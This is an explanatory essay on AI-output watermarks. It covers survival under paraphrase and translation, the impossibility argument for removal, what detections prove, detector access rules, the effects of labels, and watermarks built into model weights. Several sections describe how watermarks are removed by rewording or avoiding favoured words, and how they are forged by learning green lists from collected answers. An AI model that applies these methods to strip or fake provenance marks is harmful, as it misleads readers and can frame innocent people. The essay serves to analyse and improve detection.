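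Paraphrasing did far less damage than random deletion, probably because it leaves some phrases intact, and every run of four unchanged words still carries evidence of the watermark. Random deletion leaves few such runs, but nobody would want to use the resulting text. Chinese replies fared worse in round-trip translation, after which SynthID-Text's detector caught only 24% of the Llama replies and 21% of the Qwen replies. The mark should be even harder to detect after a one-way translation, since almost none of the original words remain.

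ConcordMark is one of 52 schemes that AI research agents submitted during the project. It treats synonyms in the preceding text as the same word, so swapping one for another there doesn't change the next word's number. The version in the table also runs a language model during detection, which takes more computation.

These figures are slightly inflated, partly because the models ran at a temperature of 1, which is higher than many services use. Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text also failed one of the team's checks on false positives, and fixing this would probably lower their detection rates by a couple of points. Robustness figures can be much more misleading than these. In an earlier round, one agent's scheme caught about 90% of paraphrases, but its detector had partly learned to recognise AI prose in general. It flagged 31% of unmarked AI replies at a supposed false positive rate of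 1%.

### Why smaller tests look worse

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, got a much worse result for SynthID-Text in a test meant to illustrate the gap between the robust marks that laws expect and what current schemes deliver. They used Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9b-it to generate marked answers to five prompts, then had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each answer. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten edited versions.

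The threshold was 0.52. The fourth original scored 0.5054, so it had missed the threshold before anyone edited it. The others scored between 0.5201 and 0.5267, so almost any rewording would have pushed them under. The summary of the fourth answer scored 0.5111, higher than the answer itself, which gives an idea of how noisy the scores are.

The team used the threshold from the MarkLLM software toolkit, but the false positive rate at a fixed threshold varies with text length. If the detector gives equal weight to 30 tournament rounds, unmarked text should score above 0.52 about 0.1% of the time at 200 tokens and about 6% of the time at 50. Five prompts are too few to establish a survival rate, but they illustrate that a weak signal doesn't survive rewording.

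*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a larger test with the same toolkit, has a similar problem. Paraphrasing erased the SynthID mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. But before paraphrasing, the detector had found the mark in only 20% of the marked texts, compared with 95% or more in the ETH tests. The ETH figures are a better guide to what the method can do when set up well, though the forensic test shows how badly it can perform otherwise.

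Paraphrasing may also affect false positives. The same forensic test flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts (5.4%) after they were paraphrased. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) warns that a threshold set for 1% false positives on unedited English may not keep that rate on paraphrased or translated text.

None of these tests used Gemini's or Claude's live watermark. Users can't turn off a deployed watermark for comparison, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out, so outsiders mostly study the open-source version. Rijo does report a figure for OpenAI's textGrain, where detection falls from about 80% to 17% after 25% of the words change.

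Greater length can make up for much of the detectability lost to paraphrasing. If 71% of paraphrased passages of about 250 tokens clear a 1% threshold, their typical z-score is about 2.9. A 1,000-token essay paraphrased in the same way would score about 5.8, and the detector would seldom miss it. This projection assumes that paraphrasing weakens the mark about equally in all texts, but it suggests that a paraphrased term paper is much easier to catch than a paraphrased product review.

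### Images

Watermarks in pictures seem to withstand ordinary handling well, although few figures have been published. Google's *SynthID-Image* reports state-of-the-art robustness to a wide range of transformations. The fake McConnell picture and Ali's sample of images from X are consistent with this. Signed metadata is far more fragile. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ordinary actions that can strip it.

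*MarkNull* (2026) describes a test of deliberate removal on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3. The SynthID watermark withstood one removal attempt and failed against more advanced ones. The sample is small, and the researchers had to ask Gemini whether the mark was still there because Google has not published the detector. Still, the result is what one would expect of a weak watermark, as Zhang and colleagues define the term.

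### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues begin with what a person who removes a mark actually needs. A student who wants to hide a model's involvement doesn't need the same essay in different words. Any essay that would earn the same grade will do. The theorem then rests on two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge quality, which means telling whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
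- The attacker can make small random changes that have some minimum chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

For any given key, only a small share of the good answers to a prompt can carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would also flag many good answers that the model never wrote. The attacker starts with a marked answer and makes small random changes one at a time, undoing any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the answer no longer depends on the one the attacker started with. It doesn't depend on the key either, since the attacker never used it. The detector will therefore flag the final answer about as rarely as it flags any unmarked text.

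In the simplest case, where every change preserves quality, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist)

Here ε_pos is the false positive rate, and ε_dist measures how much the walk still depends on its starting point. If both are 1%, the probability is 98%. The main formal theorem guarantees only about half of 1 − ε_pos, or about 45% when the false positive rate is 10%, because it assumes a connected map only for answers of at least median quality. A version with a stronger assumption guarantees close to 1 − ε_pos.

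The result doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so it covers schemes that nobody has invented yet, and keeping the key secret doesn't protect against the attack. A defender can't easily reject the second assumption, because watermarking needs something similar. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker can't replace it with another, but the sampler also had no choice of answers in which to hide a signal.

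The theorem doesn't show that removal is quick. The number of changes needed grows with the "mixing time", the number of steps before the walk's position no longer depends on where it started, and nobody knows how long that is for real essays. The theorem guarantees that the result will keep its quality, but not its meaning. It also doesn't cover weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues consider useful for filtering training data and for making cheating less convenient.

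They also tested the idea on 200-token news passages from Llama-2-7B. The average z-score of the green-list method fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and two other text watermarks weakened about as much. GPT-4 rated the edited texts between −0.07 and −0.09 against the originals, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no clear preference. An average of 1.6 is only just below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, so perhaps nearly half the green-list texts would still have exceeded it, but few would have reached the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. In preliminary tests, two older image watermarks also weakened, with only a slight loss of image quality.

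### Whether removal costs too much

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, replied that the two assumptions fail in practice. They first tested whether edits erase a text's origin. They took two answers to the same prompt, made up to 1,000 small edits to one, and asked a language model which answer the edited text came from. The model was right in all 4,555 trials, with help from stronger models on the hardest 53. They then tested whether an attacker can judge quality by comparing automated judges with human ratings of 795 edited texts. The best judge scored 77% on F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken approvals, and such errors accumulate over a long series of edits.

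They then tried to remove three watermarks from texts by Llama-3.1-70B, using seven kinds of edit. The attempts succeeded 26% of the time on average. When human reviewers discarded results that were worse than the original, the rate fell to about 10%. *MarkSec* (2026) also found that counting removals without checking quality can overstate how strong an attack is.

These results make removal look harder than the theorem might suggest, but easier than the 10% average suggests. That average covers seven kinds of edit, including several that hardly ever worked and that a real attacker wouldn't choose. With the most successful kind of edit for each watermark, the success rates after human review were 18%, 23% and 49%. These rates are rough, because they rest on ten volunteer reviewers and at most 20 reviewed texts per combination. The reviewers also required the edited text to be at least as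 good as the original, which may matter to a student but not to a spammer.

The finding about origins is also weaker than it looks. Editing a text until its original is unrecognisable is enough to remove the watermark, but a text can also lose its watermark while still being recognisably based on the original, if too few of the original word sequences survive for a detector to find the mark.

### Rewording by a second model

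The reply that removing a watermark takes too much work assumes that the attacker has no equally good unmarked model. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge this, since an attacker with such a model could use it to generate a new answer. Many people who produce scam e-mails and fake comments already have one, so they can avoid the watermark without having to remove it.

A mark's survival matters more when the marked model can do something an unmarked one can't, such as solve a hard problem or research a long report. A weaker model may then be able to reword output that it could not have produced. Zhang and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this. They used a weak model to suggest edits. When that model wrote 40 news passages by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. With separate quality checks, its small edits still weakened the watermark.

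Removing a mark probably takes less effort now, too. One tool that Harel-Canada and colleagues used took 213 seconds per step, whereas a current model can reword a page in one quick pass. They acknowledged that better automated judges might make such attacks viable, and models have improved a great deal since their tests.

Even so, the ETH results suggest that rewording a text once often fails to hide the mark. It hid the SynthID mark in only about a quarter to a third of the English replies that the detector had caught, and someone without access to the detector can't tell which ones. The model that does the rewording also has to be one that doesn't watermark its output. If Claude does it, for example, the new text carries Claude's watermark. As more closed services mark their output, people who want to remove a mark will therefore depend more on open-weight models.

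### When a rewritten text stops being the model's

Anthropic accepts that rewriting every word of a text removes Claude's watermark. It adds that it is then "arguable" whether anyone can still call the text AI-generated.

This is reasonable when a person does the rewriting. A student who reads Claude's essay and then writes her own version has chosen every word, although the argument may still be Claude's. A teacher would object if he were assessing her reasoning, but might not if he were assessing her prose. If a second model does the rewriting, the text is still just as AI-generated. Claude's part in it becomes debatable, but few readers who ask whether a machine wrote something care which machine.

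The theorem goes further, because it allows the final essay to share nothing with the first except its grade. It would be odd to say that a detector had missed Claude's essay if neither the words nor the ideas were still Claude's. The edited texts in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments stayed closer to their originals, and a judge could still match each one to its source after hundreds of changes. A text may therefore remain recognisable as the model's work well after its watermark has gone.

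## What a detected mark proves and what a missing mark leaves open

Anthropic claims only that a detected Claude watermark shows Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. It doesn't show that Claude wrote the text, because the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. It could come from another company's model, an older version of Claude, or a marked answer that someone has since reworded.

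### Translated, proofread and edited text

The strength of the mark depends on how many of the words Claude chose, which is a poor guide to who did the thinking. If a doctor writes a report in Polish and Claude translates it, the translation carries the full mark even though all the findings are hers. Heavy editing leaves a weaker mark than translation but a stronger one than proofreading. Text can also change after Claude has worked on it, so a mark in a long report may come from one summary that a colleague pasted in.

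According to Search Engine Journal, the European Commission's guidelines exempt AI translation and proofreading from the EU's marking duty, so a detected mark doesn't mean that the law required one.

Even a better detector couldn't show who did the thinking. In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp (2026) presents an argument about academic publishing that he developed with three colleagues. They concluded that even if detection were perfect, the presence of AI-influenced text may correlate poorly with how much a person contributed intellectually. A researcher who spends two years on an experiment and lets a model write it up would submit a marked paper, while one who gets the idea and the argument from a model and writes them up in her own words would submit an unmarked one.

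### From a test result to a probability

Suppose that half of 1,000 texts are AI-made, that 60% of those carry a detectable mark, and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts. It will flag 300 of the 500 AI texts and 5 of the 500 human ones, so 98% of the flagged texts are AI-made. Of the 695 texts it doesn't flag, 200 (29%) are AI-made. In this example, a detected mark makes it nearly certain that a text is AI-made, while a missing mark only lowers the probability from 50% to 29%.

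The 60% depends on how many AI texts carry a mark the checker can test for and how many of those marks survive, and it could easily be lower. A checker who can test only for Claude's mark will miss the output of every other model. If Claude wrote a quarter of the AI texts and 80% of its marks survived, the checker could find a mark in only 20% of the AI texts. A text with no detected mark would then have a 45% chance of being AI-written, only slightly below the 50% chance before the test.

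| Share of texts that are AI-made | Share of those with a detectable mark | Chance of AI if the detector finds a mark | Chance of AI if it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 29% |
| 50% | 20% | 95% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 76% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% | 51% | 4% |

All four rows follow from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of AI texts with this result ÷ share of human texts with this result)

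If a detector finds a mark in 60% of AI texts and 1% of human texts, finding a mark multiplies the odds that a text is AI-made by 60. Finding none multiplies them by 40/99, or about 0.4. If 5% of the texts are AI-made, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 60 to 19 when the detector finds a mark, which is a probability of 76%. When it finds none, the probability is 2%, which is low mainly because so few of the texts were AI-made to begin with.

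### Accusations against individuals

In a school where 5% of essays are AI-written, a flag at these rates is too unreliable to support an accusation. Out of 10,000 essays, the detector would correctly flag 300 and wrongly flag 95, so almost a quarter of the accused students would be innocent. For 99% of flags to be correct without catching fewer AI essays, the school would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 3,100. The essays would have to be roughly twice as long, because the evidence grows with the square root of a text's length.

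Repeated testing makes an honest student more likely to be flagged. Someone who writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance that a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag at least one of them. Using several companies' detectors has a similar effect. If a school needs five detectors to find marks in 60% of AI essays, and each one independently flags 1% of human essays, the combined false positive rate is 4.9%. A flagged essay then has only a 39% chance of being written by AI. The school could avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for each detector, but it would catch fewer AI essays.

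The calculation also treats every essay as either AI-made or human, but real essays often mix the two. Suppose that another 500 of the 10,000 students wrote their essays in their first language and had a model translate them, and that 60% of the translations carry a detectable mark. The detector would then flag 300 AI-written essays, 300 translations and 90 essays written without a model. A model was involved in 87% of the flagged essays, but a teacher who takes a flag to mean that AI wrote the essay would be wrong 57% of the time.

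*Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) describes a hearing where the only evidence is a number. Goldbach used to build plagiarism-detection tools, which could show a panel the copied paragraph and its publication date. AI-text detectors can't show why they flagged an essay, and he cites a test in which seven of them wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. That figure appears to date from 2023, so it may not hold for the newest detectors, and it doesn't apply to watermarks, whose false positive rate statisticians can calculate. But a student without the watermark key can't repeat the calculation, so in a hearing she would be in much the same position as a student flagged by a detector.

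A school could set its own detection threshold from past essays instead of relying on the provider's. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) proposes doing this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that judges a new case by comparing it with known ones, and considers large classes, small classes and minorities of students who write differently. In the method's basic form, flagging an essay only if it scores higher than all n comparable past essays keeps the false positive probability to at most 1/(n + 1). A school with 999 past essays can reach 1 in 1,000, but a teacher with 30 can't get below 1 in 31. If the past essays include some that students proofread with AI where the rules allowed it, the comparison also accounts for that help.

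Even then, a flag is a better reason to ask the student for drafts or an explanation of the argument than to impose a penalty. Goldbach would assess all students on how they develop and defend their work, which would make the detector much less important.

### Forged marks

Human-written text can trigger the detector by chance, but someone can also trigger it on purpose. Forgery means putting a provider's mark on text that the provider's model did not produce. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that a forger needs neither the key nor access to the detector. The forger collects many answers from the marked model and compares them with ordinary text. Word sequences that appear unusually often in the answers are probably ones that the watermark favours, so the forger makes another model favour them too.

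The team collected 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and found that about 10,000 worked nearly as well. They counted a forgery as successful if a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flagged the text as watermarked and GPT-4 rated it at least 6.5 out of 10. More than 80% of attempts succeeded against their main target, an improved version of the green-list method that earlier researchers had considered safe from forgery. The success rate was 82% to 96% against the original green-list method, depending on the model and the prompts, and 54% to 77% against the most resistant scheme. When the team reworded existing unmarked texts to add the mark, at least 74% of attempts succeeded.

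Learning the watermark's pattern also helps people remove the watermark. An ordinary paraphrasing tool almost never erased the improved green-list watermark from texts of about 1,000 tokens, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time when it avoided the words the watermark favoured.

In later work, *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) developed an adaptive version of the attack and tested whether it could remove and forge watermarks. *MarkSec* ran a small test of two forgery methods, with eight runs of 100 texts each. The detector accepted none of the texts that the models wrote normally, so chance can't explain the forgeries it accepted.

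Jovanović and colleagues tested only schemes that alter the model's word probabilities, as the green-list method does, so their results don't show how easily anyone could forge the marks in Gemini or Claude. The most resistant scheme in their tests combined the three preceding words to choose each green list. SynthID-Text uses four, which may make its pattern harder to learn.

Someone who can forge a watermark could use it to falsely accuse others of using AI. A low false positive rate makes a detected mark more convincing, but that rate applies only to text that nobody has tampered with. Suppose an editor receives a memo that a politician supposedly had AI write. The editor thinks there is a 5% chance that AI wrote it and, because the politician has enemies, a 5% chance that someone forged a mark. If the detector catches 60% of AI texts and 80% of forgeries, with a 1% false positive rate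 on other text, then the chance that AI wrote a memo with a detected mark is only 38%. If forgery were impossible, it would be 76%.

Forgery matters most where someone has a motive and controls the copy that people test. It matters much less for coursework, because the student hands in the file herself. An accuser may not even need to forge a mark. They could have Claude reword a person's text and circulate the new version as the original, so that a real mark supports a false accusation. The possibility of forgery also helps people who did use AI, because they can claim that someone forged the mark.

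Forgers could also harm providers by publishing abusive text that appears to come from a company's model. Jovanović and colleagues gave their forging model harmful prompts, all of which one of the marked models refused, and the forgeries succeeded about as often as with harmless prompts. The team could still forge marks when the provider used several keys, so changing keys is not a complete defence. A provider that kept logs could check whether its model had produced a disputed text.

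### Who can run the detector

A public detector would let accused students test their own essays, but it would also help people evade or forge a mark. When Jovanović and colleagues generated five forgeries for each prompt and kept the best, their success rate rose to almost 100%. A forger could do the same with a detector that answers only yes or no. A detector that returned exact scores would help even more, because a forger could use the scores to work out which words were green.

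Keeping the detector private prevents this, but then everyone has to trust the provider. Outsiders can't measure how often the detector makes mistakes on the kinds of text they care about, and a person it flags can't get a second opinion.

Signed metadata avoids the problem because anyone can check it without a secret key. The public tool on Anthropic's page *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads this metadata in the visitor's browser, so the file never leaves their device.

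For now, the EU lets providers restrict who can use their text watermark detectors. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published in June 2026, is a voluntary set of rules that providers can follow to show that they meet their marking duties. Under the code, providers must normally give the public a way to check any output the public may see. For watermarks in free-form text, however, they may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and Anthropic's list of eligible organisations follows this rule. The restriction must end once more reliable methods become the state of the art.

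The Code justifies this exception by the risk that text detectors will give misleading or low-confidence results, and it deals with the security of detectors separately. That risk is a sensible reason to keep unreliable results from people who might misread them, but the experts can misread them too. The experts include schools but not individual students, so a university could use a detector against a student who has no right to run it herself.

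The Code does give the accused some help. Users can download a signed record of a result, with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text, so nobody can later swap the text or invent the result. The record doesn't show that the result was correct. Providers also have to measure their detectors' error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, but the Code sets no maximum error rate. An independent laboratory with access to a detector could test its error rate and recheck disputed texts for both sides, without giving evaders unlimited attempts to beat it.

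### Whether platforms pass the finding on

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on social media platforms to check for marks and label what they find. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in two ways. They first uploaded content from ten popular AI tools that carried standard provenance signals. The platforms labelled 61% of these uploads and commonly stripped the signals afterwards, so anyone who downloaded the content to check it would have less evidence than the platform did.

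The team also collected 10,722 public posts, many on topics such as elections and public health, and had experts examine 500 of them. The deepfakes the experts identified had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labeled only 33% of them. This rate is lower partly because some of the deepfakes may have carried no signal for a platform to find. The 61% is therefore a better measure of checking alone, and the 33% is closer to the combined effect of coverage, survival and checking.

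Platforms may be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that an earlier test in 2026 by the publication Indicator found that YouTube labelled about half of the AI content it received, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14%. That test used fewer AI tools and a slightly different set of platforms, so part of the difference in results may come from the method.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

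Even a correct label reduces harm only if people respond to it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with either no label or one of several warning labels. On average, the warnings reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A plain "AI-generated" label had a smaller effect in the first experiment, 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th.

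The plain label reduced people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations in the two experiments, and neither change was statistically significant. Adding a warning that the image could mislead people increased the drop in belief to 0.34 standard deviations, but a watermark alone can't justify that warning.

People also distrust true content when it is labelled as AI-generated. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was a third the size of a "false" label's. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision, but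 a mark doesn't show this, because AI may have only translated or edited the text.

Other experiments with text had partly similar results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most such studies. It found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI's role made correct science posts less credible.

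A label may not make an argument less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

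The difference from the image experiments makes sense because, unlike a fake photograph, an argument about whether colleges should pay student-athletes is equally good or bad no matter who or what produced it. Labels are therefore less useful against mass-produced political argument, one of the uses of AI that most worries governments.

### When unlabelled content seems more genuine

If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that something is real. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person judged 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Labelling the AI images slightly raised the share of false claims that participants rejected in posts with those images, from 82.1% to 84.9%.

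The labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones, but the difference was very small and only just statistically significant. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. This would make a false caption on a genuine photograph more believable, and no watermark can detect that the caption is false.

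Labels may work better in real feeds than they did in the experiment, because of the mix of posts. A quarter of the experiment's posts illustrated true claims with realistic AI images, and the team couldn't find enough real examples, so it created them by rewriting the captions of false posts. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover to unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be specific to images.

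Two other studies of images did find that labelling only some content makes the rest seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports this effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured its size in Germany, using Instagram-style posts. Seeing labels on some images made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. This increase was about a fifth as large as the decrease in perceived authenticity when an AI image was labelled.

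This ratio gives a rough idea of how many fakes platforms need to label. If they label a share L of the fakes, the net benefit, as a fraction of what labelling every fake would achieve, is

L − 0.2(1 − L)

The result is zero when L is one sixth. Below that, the added trust in unlabelled fakes outweighs the doubt about labelled ones. At the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured, labels still help, but only about a fifth as much as complete labelling would. The estimate assumes that all fakes get equal attention and that the one-fifth ratio stays the same however many images carry labels. It leaves out genuine photographs, for which the extra trust is a benefit.

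## Open-weight models and watermarks built into the weights

The image generator Stable Diffusion had a watermark when its makers released it publicly in August 2022. The script that came with it generated a picture with the network, then hid a signal in the finished pixels in a separate step. The weights played no part in the watermarking, so anyone who skipped that step got the same picture without the mark. Other programmers could also build their own software around the weights and did not have to include the watermark.

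Text watermarks have the same weakness once a developer publishes a language model's weights, because users then run the sampler themselves. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that someone who has the weights can compute the next-word probabilities and draw a word from them directly. This takes no key and produces the model's ordinary output, with no loss of quality.

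A company that hosts an open-weight model as a service runs the sampler itself, so it can mark everything its customers generate. Users can skip the watermark only when they run the model on computers they control.

### Moving the mark into the probabilities

*Mark Your LLM* (2025) therefore treats embedding the watermark in the parameters as the key requirement for open models, an approach that EU policy also encourages. The paper distinguishes proving that someone copied the model, for which a mark that appears for some inputs is enough, from tracing text. Tracing needs a mark that appears in as many answers as possible, since nobody knows in advance which answer someone will misuse.

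Building the mark into the weights makes it harder to protect the quality of the text. Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text can preserve the model's probabilities on average because they replace the sampler's randomness. The weights determine only the probabilities, so a mark in the weights has to change those probabilities. The developer must then find a change large enough to detect but too small to harm the writing.

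### Training a model to imitate marked text

One approach is to train a model to write as if a watermarking sampler were running. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, by Gu and colleagues, does this by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to copy a "teacher", here an ordinary model with a watermark in its sampler. The student can learn from the teacher in two ways.

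In the simpler version, the teacher writes a large amount of marked text and the student trains on it. In the other, the student sees the teacher's altered probabilities at every position and learns to match them. If q stands for the teacher's probabilities after watermarking and p for the student's own, training minimises

Σₜ KL( q(· | earlier words) ‖ p(· | earlier words) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The second version gives the student far more information per word, because it learns how much the watermark favours every possible word and not only which one the teacher happened to pick. In both versions, the developer publishes the student and checks texts with the teacher's usual detector.

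The student learns the pattern imperfectly. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRO*, trained Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate a green-list watermark with δ at 1. In random pairs of one marked and one unmarked text, the marked text scored higher 99% of the time when the teacher wrote it, but only 84% of the time when the student did. Training with δ at 2 brought the student up to 99%, at a cost in quality. Its perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.0. (Perplexity measures how hard a second model finds a text to predict. At a perplexity of 5, that model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.)

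Xue and colleagues blame the arbitrariness of the green lists. The lists for different preceding words are unrelated, so the student has to memorise each one. When each list depended on the two preceding words, the marked text won only 54% of the pairs, barely better than chance. This is a problem for security, because lists that depend on more words are harder for a forger to work out.

### GaussMark's secret change to the weights

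Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, skip the training and alter the weights directly. The method rests on the observation that small random changes to a language model's weights usually do little harm. The developer marks a model in three steps:

1. Choose one matrix of weights in one layer of the network.
2. For each weight in it, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation σ. The list of these numbers, ξ, is the key.
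3. Add each number to its weight and publish the altered model, but keep ξ and the original weights secret.

To check a text, the developer runs it through the original model and computes a gradient, g. For each weight in the chosen matrix, the gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability of the text would rise if that weight increased slightly. The detector then measures how well the gradient lines up with the secret change:

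ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

The numerator is the sum of each secret number times the matching entry of the gradient. The denominator is σ times the length of the gradient, so that texts don't get high scores just because their gradients are large.

Text from the altered model tends to score above zero because adding ξ to the weights changes the log-probability of a text by roughly ξ · g. If that product is 0.05 for one continuation and −0.05 for another, the first becomes about 5% more likely and the second about 5% less likely. The altered model therefore generates texts with positive products more often than the original.

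Text written without the altered model is independent of ξ. For such a text, g is a fixed list of numbers, and each entry of ξ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the products ξᵢgᵢ average zero. Their sum has variance σ²(g₁² + g₂² + …) = σ²‖g‖². Dividing the sum by its standard deviation, σ‖g‖, gives the score ψ, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because ξ is normally distributed, ψ follows the standard normal distribution exactly, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The argument makes no assumption about the text, so it holds whether a person or another model wrote it.

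An example with four weights shows the calculation, with σ = 0.01 and ξ = (0.012, −0.008, 0.005, −0.011). A marked text might have the gradient (3, −1, 2, −2), whose signs all match those of ξ. The products add up to 0.076 and the gradient's length is 4.24, so ψ is 1.8. An unrelated text with the gradient (2, 3, 1, 1) has products that nearly cancel, so it scores −0.15. No text could score above 1.9 with these four weights, but a real matrix has millions, so scores can be much higher.

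Block and colleagues explain the advantage of many weights with a simplified model that outputs d numbers, each equal to one weight plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. When σ, the typical change to each weight, is small, marked output typically scores about σ√d. With a σ of 0.01 and a million weights, the score is about 10, even though the change to each weight is only a hundredth of the noise. Language models follow this formula less closely, and their scores are much lower.

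The 1% rate is an average over all the keys the developer might have drawn, but a released model has only one. If the gradients of ordinary English texts point partly in the same direction, an unlucky key could raise all their scores together, and the detector would wrongly flag more than 1% of them. A developer can check for this before release by scoring a large collection of human-written text.

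### GaussMark's effect on quality

Block and colleagues tested marked and unmarked versions of three models on language-understanding tasks and school mathematics problems, and had GPT-4o judge their outputs head to head.

| Model | Language tasks, unmarked and marked | Mathematics, unmarked and marked | Marked answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1%, 70.9% | 63.0%, 61.1% | 45% |
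| Mistral-7B | 68.4%, 70.3% | 42.9%, 43.2% | 50% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 64.5%, 64.9% | 84.2%, 85.5% | 49% |

The standard errors are about three percentage points for the language tasks and one for mathematics, so none of the differences is clear evidence of harm or benefit. The tests could easily miss a loss of a point or two. The marked Llama's 45% is just below the 46% to 54% range that the judge produced when comparing the unmarked model with itself.

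GaussMark doesn't slow generation, and its detector takes less than a second to check 1,000 tokens. The basic test also uses the prompt, which a checker rarely has, but the results changed little when the prompt was wrong or missing. Phi-3.5-Mini was the hardest of the three models to mark; it had been trained to follow instructions, and its next word is more predictable.

The method has to be tuned to each model. When Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi tested it in *OpenStamp* (2026), they used a σ of 0.04 for Llama-2-7B and 0.005 for Mistral-7B, an eightfold difference between two models of about the same size.

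### MarkTune, PRO and OpenStamp

Part of GaussMark's random change to the weights damages the text. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts from a weak GaussMark change and improves it by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. The model writes a text, receives the text's ψ as its reward, and is penalized if it becomes worse at predicting good human writing. Over many rounds, it learns to write text that scores highly without losing fluency. The test doesn't change, and the secret key still has no connection to text written without the marked model, so the false positive rate calculation remains valid.

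Zhao and colleagues generated 500 texts of 200 tokens with each method, using prompts from news articles. The table gives the share of texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Qwen3-4B, detected | Qwen3-4B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, detected | Llama-2-7B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.92 | – | 6.55 |
| Distilled green-list | 76.2% | 5.54 | 58.2% | 7.04 |
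| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 | 71.2% | 6.78 |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 98.2% | 6.75 |
| SynthID-Text, in the sampler | 98.6% | 5.05 | 99.4% | 6.73 |

On unmodified models, then, a mark in the weights can come close to one in the sampler in both detection and quality.

PRO aims to make the lists easier to learn. A small second network selects which next words to favour based on the preceding words, and it trains together with the language model so that the language model can reproduce the pattern. The developer keeps the small network and uses it as the detector. To help the mark survive later changes to the model, PRO repeatedly finds the small weight change that would weaken the mark most, and trains the model to keep the mark despite that change. On Llama-3-8B, PRO detected 99.0% of watermarked texts, compared with 95.6% for a distilled green-list mark, and its texts had a lower perplexity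 (4.2 against 4.9). These detection rates allow 5% false positives, so they are easier to reach than those in the table above.

OpenStamp puts the watermark in the network's last layer, which turns the network's internal summary of the text so far into a score for every word. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) had already used this layer to give each word a small boost or penalty that stays the same in every context. OpenStamp instead uses 254 green lists and chooses among them by the meaning of the passage. The first of three matrices maps passages with similar meanings to similar positions, the second selects a list for each position, and the third raises the scores of the words on that list. The developer multiplies the three into a single matrix and adds it to the layer, so the published model has no extra parts.

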